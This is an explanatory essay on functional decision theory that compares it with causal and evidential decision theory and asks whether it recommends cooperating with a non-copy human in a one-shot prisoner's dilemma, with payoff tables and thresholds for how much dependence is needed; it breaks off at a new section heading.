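# Does functional decision theory recommend cooperating with humans who are not copies of the agent?

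## The prisoner's dilemma, three decision theories and the case of a human opponent

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent asks which output of her own decision procedure would have the best consequences, counting everything that depends on that output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as a rival to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). FDT is best known for recommending that an agent cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, whereas CDT recommends defecting. It is harder to determine whether FDT also recommends cooperating with an ordinary human.

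### The game and its payoffs

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to "cooperate" or "defect" without knowing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering it in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make it easier for an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

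The payoffs below replace prison sentences, which are awkward to calculate with. In each cell, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
| **Agent defects** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

The numbers measure utility, which is how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. They already include any fondness the agent has for the other player and any guilt it would feel about defecting. Someone who cooperates out of kindness may therefore not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because kindness can change the payoffs enough to make it a different game.

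If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 7 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. If the other player defects, the agent gets 1 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. She gains 3 by defecting in either case, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the other player. Two players who follow this argument get 4 each, when they could have had 7 each by cooperating.

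Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 7 to 10 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 1 to 4 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 4 to 1. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with some probability always gains by shifting that probability to defection.

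In this game, defecting adds 3 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 6 to the other player's, whatever the other player does.

All of this assumes that the players meet once. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash pointed out in comments on their draft that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Over many rounds a player can reward cooperation and punish defection, which gives even a selfish player an ordinary reason to cooperate. A one-shot game offers no such reason, so it is the useful test for theories of choice.

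### Three ways of comparing acts

CDT, EDT and FDT agree that an agent should maximise expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares write the total for an act *a* like this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

In this formula, *o* is an outcome, U(o) is its utility, *x* is whatever the agent has observed, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of the outcome in a hypothetical situation where the agent does *a*. The hooked arrow means something different in each theory because each constructs that situation differently.

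EDT's recipe is the simplest. It says to choose the act that would be the best news, using ordinary conditional probabilities:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs. V is the utility she ends up with, E takes its expected value, and the upright bar means "given that". The operator argmaxₐ picks the act that makes the quantity after it largest. So for each act, the agent supposes she has learned that she did it and works out how much utility she would then expect.

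Learning that someone took an action can be evidence of facts that the action itself would not bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she in fact took the $100, she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead. CDT and FDT both hold that decisions should rest on counterfactuals of this kind, not on what we would infer from learning that the action was taken.

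CDT says to choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The new symbol G stands for a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. The other new symbol, the *do* operator, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to *a* and recalculates the probabilities of the act's direct and indirect effects. Everything else keeps the probability it had before, including events that tend to accompany the act but aren't caused by it.

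FDT keeps the operator and applies it somewhere else. It says to choose the output of one's decision procedure that has the best consequences, counting everything that depends on that output:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The expression in quotation marks is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for the output of her decision procedure, given her beliefs, her graph and her observations. Her physical act depends on that variable, and other things may too, so the graph has to record logical and mathematical connections as well as causal ones. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein, summarizes the difference from CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

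### Playing against a twin

In another version of the dilemma, the other player is the agent's psychological twin, who has the same information and weighs the same considerations in the same way. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and neither's choice causally affects the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares use payoffs of up to $1,001,000, but those in the table above work just as well.

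An EDT agent cooperates because she conditions on her act. Given that she cooperates, her twin does too, and she gets 7. Given that she defects, her twin does too, and she gets 4.

A CDT agent starts from some probability *q* that her twin will cooperate. She cannot affect it, so she uses the same *q* for both acts:

- Cooperating: 7q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 6q
- Defecting: 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q

Defecting yields 3 more than cooperating for every value of *q*. This calculation restates the dominance argument. She defects, her twin goes through the same steps and also defects, and each gets 4.

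An FDT agent considers each possible output of the procedure that both players run. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 7; if it is "defect", both defect and she gets 4. So she cooperates. Her figures are the same as the EDT agent's, but she gets them by asking what would happen if the output were different, which is closer to CDT's method.

Defenders of CDT accept that twins who cooperate get more than twins who defect, but they still consider defection rational. Lewis (1979) states this position starkly in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box and a visible thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the thousand. Lewis rebuilt the prisoner's dilemma so that each prisoner may defect by taking a thousand dollars, and receives a million if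 and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. He held that taking the thousand is rational however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because a prisoner's choice does not affect whether he gets his million, and taking the thousand leaves him a thousand dollars better off than he would otherwise have been.

The argument depends on what "would otherwise have been" means. When a CDT agent imagines cooperating against a twin who defects, she changes her own act and holds the twin's act fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this changes a procedure's output in one place but not in another, like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the twins' choices must match, switching from cooperation to defection makes the agent worse off, so defection no longer dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares think dominance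 cannot be a neutral test between the theories because each theory has its own notion of it. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers obtain.

The standard reply is that some situations reward irrational people, so getting rich in one of them does not show that a choice was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a situation would have to reward agents for the theory they hold, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, still defends CDT and concludes that not cooperating is the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma, given the usual assumptions about what the players want. He notes that these assumptions leave out most people's actual motives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning agents that form part of the world they predict, favours cooperation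 for an agent that recognises its opponent as functionally the same. This dispute affects whether anyone should follow FDT's recommendation, but not what FDT recommends.

### Dependence and mere correlation

FDT's answer in the twin case depends on the claim that the twin's choice would vary with the output of the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds when two systems compute the same function, or when one models the other, so that their outputs would vary together.

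Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them. The calculators don't need a shared history either. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators at opposite ends of the universe, the displays would still agree. A stray cosmic ray could cause an error in one of the calculators, so the inference isn't certain, but a small chance of error only weakens the link.

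The dependence that FDT recognises includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Suppose that this calculator is pink and that, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Choosing a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the Tokyo calculator, so FDT recognises no dependence between the two colours even though they match.

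FDT and EDT treat correlations like this one differently. The usual example is the *smoking lesion*, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99 times in 100; people without the lesion get the cancer once in 100 times. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. On the simplest model, in which everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an EDT agent expects 990,000 if she refrains and 11,000 if she smokes. She therefore refrains, even though this does not reduce her chance of cancer. A CDT agent smokes, because her act has no effect on that chance. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision function or contain a model of it, so she keeps the probability of cancer the same when she imagines a different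 output.

The example is weak evidence against EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so lighting the cigarette tells her nothing more. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this defence works here, call the problem "badly confused", and rest their case against EDT on other examples. The example still shows which correlations FDT ignores.

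*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case closer to dealings between people. A Newcomb predictor bases her predictions only on eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, so she is right about nearly all of them. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows her method still takes both boxes, because the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent's decision procedure had yielded. A good statistical record is therefore not enough to establish subjunctive dependence without some knowledge of how the predictor achieved it.

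FDT has no general method for finding out whether a human opponent's choice depends on the agent's decision. Its formula takes as given the graph G, which specifies what depends on what. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the other kinds of dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also concedes that there is no full theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. This gap matters little in the twin and pink calculator examples, which stipulate the dependence, but an agent facing a human stranger has no such stipulation to rely on.

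### From a twin to a human being

In most situations the three theories give the same advice. They agree whenever the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says that "FDT usually behaves similarly to CDT." It then describes an exception, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two agents who know that they are both following FDT. These two cooperate because each runs the same decision-making procedure and is "effectively choosing for both agents at once".

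That exception already covers more than twins, since two followers of FDT are linked by using the same procedure and knowing that they share it, even if they have different histories, characters and bodies. Soares extends the idea to a New Year's resolution, which he treats as a prisoner's dilemma against his own future selves, who he says reason "more or less the same way I do". Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If the ten know one another to be CDT agents, none of them votes unless already convinced that the others will. In a group of FDT agents, everyone votes because each expects the others to reason the same way.

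A human opponent is usually not a duplicate of the agent or a later stage of the same person, and has very likely never heard of FDT. Lewis remarked that the most readily available replica of oneself is another person in the same predicament, though "most likely you are not a very exact replica of me". He added that even a poor replica may have some predictive power, and that a little can be enough to make the theories disagree. But Lewis was treating resemblance as evidence, which is what matters to EDT. An FDT agent needs to know whether the resemblance is like that of the two calculators or like that of the two pink cases.

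Experiments with real twins do not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions experiments in which twins, identical or fraternal, cooperated more often than strangers, but adds that nothing suggests they reasoned as FDT prescribes. Affection would explain their cooperation equally well, and affection is part of the payoffs.

A human is not a copy of the agent, so any argument that FDT recommends cooperating with one has to rest on something other than identity. The first question is whether the human's choice depends on the agent's at all, and the answer depends on what counts as the same procedure, which is disputed. Any such dependence will be imperfect, so the next step is to calculate how much would make up for the 3 points that cooperating gives up, and then to estimate from how people actually choose whether there is that much. A human who tries to predict the agent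 may create a dependence that similarity alone does not. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, so a recommendation to cooperate has to be reconciled with equilibrium reasoning, and much of that depends on what the players' common knowledge of each other's rationality is assumed to include.

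## Deciding whether the human's choice depends on yours

To apply FDT to a human opponent, the agent first has to draw the graph that the theory takes as given. For this game, the graph needs only four nodes: the output of her decision procedure, her act, the human's act and her payoff. Arrows run from the procedure's output to her act and from each act to the payoff. She then has to decide whether an arrow also runs from the procedure's output to the human's act.

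### Same, similar and independent procedures

If the human runs the same procedure on the same problem, the human's choice depends on the agent's as strongly as the twin's did, even if the two players differ in ways that don't affect the decision. The agent compares 7 for mutual cooperation with 4 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

A human who runs a procedure similar to the agent's will often, but not always, reach the same decision. He may give weight to something she ignores, or lose track of the reasoning partway through. As with the calculators, a chance of error weakens the dependence without eliminating it. The agent's expected payoff from cooperating then falls below 7, and her expected payoff from defecting rises above 4. Cooperating is still worthwhile if its expected payoff remains the higher of the two.

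The human's choice may also be independent of hers, in which case no arrow leads to it from her procedure. Suppose she thinks he will cooperate with probability 0.9. That probability stays the same whichever output she imagines, so she expects a payoff of 6.4 from cooperating and 9.4 from defecting. Her procedure can affect her payoff only through her own act, so intervening on the procedure, as in FDT, gives the same result as intervening on the act, as in CDT. Both theories recommend defecting. The human's good character raises both expected payoffs equally, so it gives her no reason to cooperate.

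An ordinary causal graph does not distinguish a copy from an independent stranger. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, draw one for a dilemma between two identical programs. Each act has an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow joins the acts because neither causes the other. The graph for a stranger would look the same. Soares and Fallenstein object that the graph for the programs leaves out a logical connection, since one program cannot cooperate while the other defects.

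MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show where that connection belongs. In a mechanised graph, every variable has an extra node above it for the mechanism that sets its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In their version of the twin dilemma, the players have identical source code, and there are two ways to imagine changing the agent's rule. We can imagine that the code compiles differently on her machine alone. The twin's rule then stays as it was, and the code is just a common cause that explains why the two rules normally match. Or we can imagine that this code compiles differently everywhere, which changes the twin's rule too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with this wider effect a logical-causal model, and they define FDT as maximising

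E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

in such a model. U is the agent's utility, D̃ is her decision rule and d̃ is the particular rule she is considering.

This definition isolates the logical arrow, which is the only part of FDT that produces cooperation in a one-shot dilemma. FDT also differs from CDT in choosing whole rules and in evaluating them without first updating on the agent's observations. But a version of CDT with both of these features still defects against a twin, because in a physical graph the agent's rule does not affect the twin's. A version of FDT that does update still cooperates. An agent facing a human therefore cannot make up for a missing arrow by resolving to follow good rules.

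### How much of the mind has to match

Unlike programs, humans don't have source code that someone can compare line by line, so the agent needs some other standard for what counts as the same procedure.

On a permissive reading of FDT, only the part of the mind that settles this decision has to match. If someone filling in a tax return and someone splitting a restaurant bill both have to add 62 and 48, both results depend on that sum. Likewise, if two players with different memories, tastes and moods each reduce the game to its four payoffs and resolve it by the same steps, those steps are one calculation carried out twice. The same two people would probably name different favourite songs, because that choice draws on everything in which they differ. A person could therefore share a procedure with a stranger in a simple dilemma but with nobody in a decision that draws on her personal history.

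Two of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples fit this reading. In one, two calculators can differ in design and still give equivalent answers. In the other, which is much like Soares's New Year's resolution, an agent is deciding whether to go to the gym. If there are "no relevant differences" between today's decision and next week's, she should assume that she will go next week if she goes today. She will have changed in many ways by then, but only the relevant changes matter. However, this example involves one person at different times, and two strangers probably differ in more relevant ways.

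To reach cooperation on the permissive reading, the agent must also treat herself as choosing the output of the shared calculation itself. Suppose she instead draws that calculation on her graph as a node that feeds into her own procedure and, separately, into the human's. Setting her procedure's output to "defect" then changes neither the shared calculation nor the human's act, so she defects, just as she would if she treated the twins' source code as only a common cause.

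Doing that is not part of FDT's formula, because its node is tied to her own beliefs, graph and observations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise describes an agent as a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", where credences are degrees of belief, and holds that all instances of one function vary together. This supports a strict reading, on which a slight difference in the procedure or its inputs makes a different function. No two strangers have all the same beliefs, so the strict reading, taken literally, implies that almost every human opponent computes a different function from hers, including people who have studied FDT and are trying to follow it.

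A commenter in *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion. The commenter argues that even if someone worked out how to reason about a procedure producing a different output, the result would only be "Self-FDT", which might sometimes cooperate with other agents but would do so reliably only with copies that match its source code exactly. The commenter thinks the theory also needs a test of whether two agents are similar enough, preferably applied to each decision separately, since two agents could pass for one choice and fail for another. Such a test would put the permissive reading into practice. The commenter therefore disagrees less about what FDT should recommend than about whether the theory currently recommends it.

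The same commenter warns against adopting FDT's conclusions without its reasoning. In the commenter's example, a highly intelligent human sees that a certain machine cooperates with FDT agents, works out that an FDT agent would cooperate here, and so cooperates too. The machine defects because it has worked out that this human would cooperate whatever the machine did.

FDT's proponents clearly want it to cover near-copies. Soares and Fallenstein write that the opponent "need not be a perfect copy", and think it prudent to cooperate with someone guaranteed to take the same action as the agent 90% of the time. But they do not derive this result from FDT or say what guarantees the match. Two people might choose alike that often because they reason alike, or because nearly everybody cooperates in that sort of game, and FDT treats these situations differently.

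Similar steps also do not guarantee similar choices. For example, changing a single minus sign in a program can reverse its answer to every problem. Programs can agree without sharing steps, as when two sorting programs with no line in common always produce the same list. Logical dependence therefore seems fragile, because a tiny change in one player's procedure could break it.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the related objection that FDT's recommendations can change too suddenly. He imagines a series of Newcomb problems that begins with a physical process no more like a predictor than the smoking lesion is, and the process becomes slightly more like a predictor at each step. At some step FDT must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that such a tiny physical change could alter what is rational.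 A similar series could run from the agent's twin to a complete stranger, with each opponent differing very slightly from the one before.

Every theory that maximises expected utility has points where its recommendation switches, and these are usually harmless because the options are almost equally good there. This answers the objection if dependence fades gradually along the series of opponents. On the strict reading, however, dependence disappears between one opponent and the next. Cooperating would go from 3 points better than defecting to 3 points worse, so the objection would still apply.

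### Whether there is a fact about the procedure

Both readings assume that there is a fact about which procedure a person runs, which MacAskill denies. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign marks negative numbers in that country, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then gives its negative. If it marks positive numbers there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In MacAskill's view, there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact determines whether they run the same algorithm. If he is right, whether a human runs the agent's procedure depends on how we interpret the human's brain, and so does FDT's advice.

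The calculator example does not quite establish this. Subjunctive dependence requires outputs to vary together, which they can do without looking the same. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, both calculators would have displayed something different, whatever the minus sign means. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs also determine what each output means. The human's act counts as cooperation if it adds 6 to the agent's payoff, whatever he is thinking.

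The steps that lead to the act are harder to identify. MacAskill says that, on most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, so very many processes run very many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to mirror the agent's decision procedure, and she would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined the procedure giving a different output. FDT needs an account of computation that excludes such accidental matches. MacAskill agrees that supplying one would be the best response, but he doubts that existing accounts can do it.

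Abram Demski, who works on related decision theories, replied in a comment on MacAskill's published critique that other decision theories also face the problems behind this indeterminacy. He added that "FDT" was meant to name a family of theories, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. The first point may be right in general, but it helps little with human opponents, because an FDT agent has to know what a stranger's brain computes to decide whether to cooperate, while a CDT agent can defect without knowing anything about it. The second point leaves open whether any particular theory in the family recommends cooperating with humans.

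MacAskill also argues that FDT does not account for most of the ways people can actually predict a choice. In one example, a predictor in Newcomb's problem relies only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. As in the eye-colour case, FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the original motivation for FDT. Demski suggested to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the result.

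If two players' choices depend on each other only when both use the same reasoning, then coming from the same country does not make their choices dependent, even if people from that country mostly choose alike. Their schools might have taught them both to settle such problems by the same line of reasoning. Their choices could then depend on each other, but because of that reasoning and not their nationality.

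### Imagining a different output

Even if the agent has established that she and the human run the same procedure, she must still imagine it giving each of two outputs, although it can give only one. The output of a mathematical function is a mathematical fact. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, complains that there are no good models for supposing that such a fact were different.

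Mathematicians suppose impossible things when they prove a claim by contradiction, as when they assume that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. But every statement follows from an impossible assumption. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, an agent who cooperates could conclude that, if her procedure had told her to defect, the human would have defected, and also that he would have cooperated. She would then have no definite outcome of defecting to compare with the outcome of cooperating. Schwarz adds that she would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. Her revised beliefs would then violate the laws of probability, but the expected-utility theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on assumes that her beliefs obey those laws.

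Schwarz also asks whether the procedure's output for other problems would have stayed the same if its output for this one had been different. This matters a good deal with human opponents, because two people rarely see a game exactly the same way. The human might suspect that the experimenter is lying about the payoffs when the agent does not. Strictly speaking, he would then be feeding a different problem into the procedure. If the agent holds the output for his version fixed, his choice is independent of hers, but if she lets it vary, she needs to know which other versions should vary as well.

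Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictions, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how someone's prediction would change if her output did. The comparison has some force, because an agent who is still deliberating does not know her output, and so resembles a mathematician considering an open conjecture more than one who assumes a largest prime. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of how such reasoning works, and Kocurek starts from that concession in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still describes the theory as too underspecified to give any real recommendations. That seems too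 harsh for exact copies, where even Schwarz agrees that FDT recommends cooperating, but it is close to the truth for human strangers.

Another objection, from Schwarz, is that when an FDT agent supposes that FDT recommends an act, the supposition changes what every follower of FDT does, past or present. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children. When a commenter objected that the example leads to an endless regress of fathers, Schwarz answered that he had imperfectly reliable connections in mind.

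Anyone who rejects FDT's verdict in that story has to be careful about the reason, because the same broad supposition lets two followers of FDT cooperate. That supposition also does not cover most human opponents, unless they follow FDT without knowing it. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. This could be true, so it avoids the problem with impossible suppositions. She would still have to work out whether the human is the same kind of agent.

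Schwarz would rather get cooperation by building a CDT agent who cares about other people. Suppose the payoff table listed money, and each player valued the other's money as much as their own. Mutual cooperation would be worth 14 to each player, mutual defection 8, and an outcome where only one player cooperates 11. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other player did. But this changes the game, and such concern would not make the human's choice depend on the agent's procedure.

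### Why observation does not supply the arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT lacks a method for inferring subjunctive dependence. MacDermott and colleagues clarify this gap by comparing what each theory would need to find out. An EDT agent can watch similar people face the same decision and record what they do and how they fare. A CDT agent can, in principle, run a trial that randomly assigns acts to such people, so that nobody could have foreseen the assignments. No comparable experiment is known for FDT. Random assignment disconnects a person's act from their reasoning, and FDT needs to preserve that connection. The experimenter would instead have to change the result of a calculation everywhere it takes place.

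MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It evaluates decision rules by ordinary conditional probabilities, without updating on the agent's observations, so she could learn what she needs from data. They think it differs from FDT only on questionably defined problems such as the smoking lesion. But with a human opponent, she would learn from the data how often people's choices match, not why. She would still have to check whether the correlation holds once she takes her own motives into account.

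In practice, the agent has to ask why the human chooses as he does, and whether he would have chosen differently if her reasoning had reached a different conclusion.

### Cooperating for the same reason and for different reasons

Suppose Ana follows FDT and is about to play one round with Ben, using the payoffs above. Ben thinks, "We face the same payoffs and reason about them in the same way, so we will both do whatever this reasoning leads to. I would rather have 7 than 4." Ana reasons the same way, and each knows this about the other. When she imagines her reasoning ending in "defect", she has to imagine Ben's ending there too, so she compares 7 with 4 and cooperates.

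Now suppose Ana is playing Clara instead. As a child, Clara learned never to take advantage of a stranger, and she applies the rule without looking at the payoffs. If Ana cooperates too, the result will look the same as with Ben. But Clara would still cooperate if Ana's reasoning led her to defect. Ana therefore gets 7 if she cooperates and 10 if she defects, so FDT recommends defecting.

Ana can't tell whether she is facing Ben or Clara by watching one game, but she might be able to by changing the payoffs. If mutual defection gave each player 8 instead of 4, Ben would defect and Clara would not.

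Dev is harder to classify. He asks, "What if everyone did that?", compares everyone getting 7 with everyone getting 4, and cooperates. Like Ben, he would defect if mutual defection gave each player 8. But if a coin toss decided the other player's choice, Ana and Ben would defect and Dev would still cooperate, because he asks the same question whoever or whatever he is playing against.

| Ana's opponent | Ana's payoff if her reasoning outputs "cooperate" | Ana's payoff if it outputs "defect" | FDT's advice to Ana |
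|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who reasons as she does | 7 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Clara, who follows a fixed rule | 7 | 10 | Defect |
| Dev, on the permissive reading | 7 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Dev, on the strict reading | 7 | 10 | Defect |

On the permissive reading, Ana and Dev share the comparison of 7 with 4, which determines what each of them does. On the strict reading, their different answers to the coin toss show that they compute different functions. What Dev would have done if Ana had defected depends on her reason for defecting. He would have defected too if the comparison had come out the other way, but he would still have cooperated if she had defected because she decided that his choice did not depend on hers. Ana is considering this second possibility when she asks whether there is an arrow between them.

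Ana will rarely know enough about a stranger to tell whether he is more like Ben, Clara or Dev. So she has to estimate how likely his choice is to follow hers, and work out how likely that must be for cooperating to be worthwhile.

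## Calculating how much dependence is enough

FDT recommends that Ana cooperate if the human's choice is certain to follow hers, and defect if his choice is independent of hers. The payoffs determine the level of dependence between these extremes at which the recommendation changes, so she can calculate it before she knows anything about the person she is playing.

### The match probability

Game theorists label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by letter. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, R (reward) is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the payoff for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) is the payoff for cooperating against someone who defects. In the table used so far, T = 10, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 1.

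Suppose the human makes the same choice as Ana with probability p, whichever choice that is. This match probability gives her the following expected payoffs:

- Cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
- Defecting: pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

If the choices match, Ana gains R − P by cooperating, because she gets the reward instead of the punishment. If they differ, she loses T − S, because she is the sucker instead of the lone defector. With these payoffs she stands to gain 3 or lose 9, so cooperating is better only if a match is more than three times as likely as a mismatch, which means a probability above 0.75.

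An example in Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) agrees with the formula. Topper uses the same payoffs, supposes that two agents' decisions are "80% correlated", and concludes that cooperating is still best. If this means a match probability of 0.8, cooperating yields 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and defecting yields 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. At 0.7, cooperating yields 5.2 and defecting yields 5.8, so FDT recommends defecting.

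The threshold is much lower in the version of the dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Compared with defecting, cooperating would gain Ana $999,000 if the choices match and lose her $1,001,000 if they differ, so p has to exceed only 0.5005. A p of 0.5 is never enough, because in every prisoner's dilemma T is greater than R and P is greater than S, which makes the possible loss larger than the possible gain.

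Lewis found the same figure for his version, which has the same payoffs. He wrote the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand dollars divided by the value of the million. Below it, he noted, all theories of rationality recommend defecting. Two players can fall below it because they are not much alike, because both tend to choose at random, or because the thousand is worth too much compared with the million.

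### Costs, benefits and the degree of dependence

The match probability is convenient when the human is equally likely to match Ana whichever way she chooses. Often he is not. Let a be the probability that he cooperates if her procedure outputs "cooperate", and b the probability that he cooperates if it outputs "defect". The degree of dependence, d, is a − b. Ana's expected payoffs are now:

- Cooperating: 7a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 6a
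- Defecting: 10b + 4(1 − b) = 4 + 6b

Cooperating lowers Ana's payoff by 3 whatever the human does, and his cooperation raises it by 6. If her cooperating raises the probability that he cooperates by d, her expected gain from cooperating is 6d − 3. She should therefore cooperate if d is greater than 0.5.

The same threshold applies to any game in which cooperating helps the other player twice as much as it hurts the cooperator. Suppose each player must either accept a 1% chance of dying or impose a 2% chance of death on the other. Cooperating raises a player's own risk by one percentage point and lowers the other's by two, so d must again exceed 0.5. In the million-dollar game, cooperating costs a player $1,000 and gives the other $1,000,000, so d only has to exceed 0.001.

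If the human is equally likely to match either choice, d equals 2p − 1, where p is the match probability. A match probability of 0.75 therefore gives a d of 0.5, and one of 0.5005 gives a d of 0.001. Topper's phrase "80% correlated" is ambiguous because it could mean a match probability of 0.8, which gives a d of 0.6, or a d of 0.8, which requires a match probability of 0.9.

The essay *A Case for Cooperation* measures the connection on a similar scale, from −1 for players who always choose differently, through 0 for independent players, to 1 for clones. It also finds a threshold above which cooperating is best. In its version, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and two if both talk. If only one talks, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Staying silent adds one year to a prisoner's own sentence and takes two years off the other's, so the threshold is again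 0.5.

However, the essay attributes the correlation to common causes such as upbringing, values and shared information. It compares the players to two sealed envelopes containing the same letter, one sent to Alice and the other to Bob. Alice learns what is in Bob's envelope when she opens her own, which gives an EDT agent good reason to count the correlation, but her envelope does not determine what is in his. An FDT agent can use the formula only if d measures how much the human's choice would vary with the output of the agent's procedure, which may be much less than the correlation between their choices.

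The rule that d must exceed 0.5 also requires that defecting gain Ana 3 points whether her opponent cooperates or defects. If mutual defection gave her 2 points instead of 4, defecting would still gain her 3 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and d alone would no longer determine what she should do. For example, two opponents could both have a d of 0.3. The first cooperates 30% of the time if Ana cooperates and never if she defects, so she should cooperate, which gives her 2.8 points on average instead of 2. The second always cooperates if Ana does and cooperates 70% of the time if she defects, so she should defect, which gives her 7.6 points on average instead of 7.

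A shared procedure could also have both players randomise independently, a possibility that *A Case for Cooperation* also works through. If both players cooperate with probability x under the running payoffs, each has an expected payoff of 4 + 3x, so certain cooperation is best. But if the temptation payoff were 20, each would do best by cooperating 65% of the time. The expected payoff would then be about 8.2, compared with 7 for certain cooperation, because the occasional 20 more than makes up for the occasional 1.

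### Why a cooperative human is not enough

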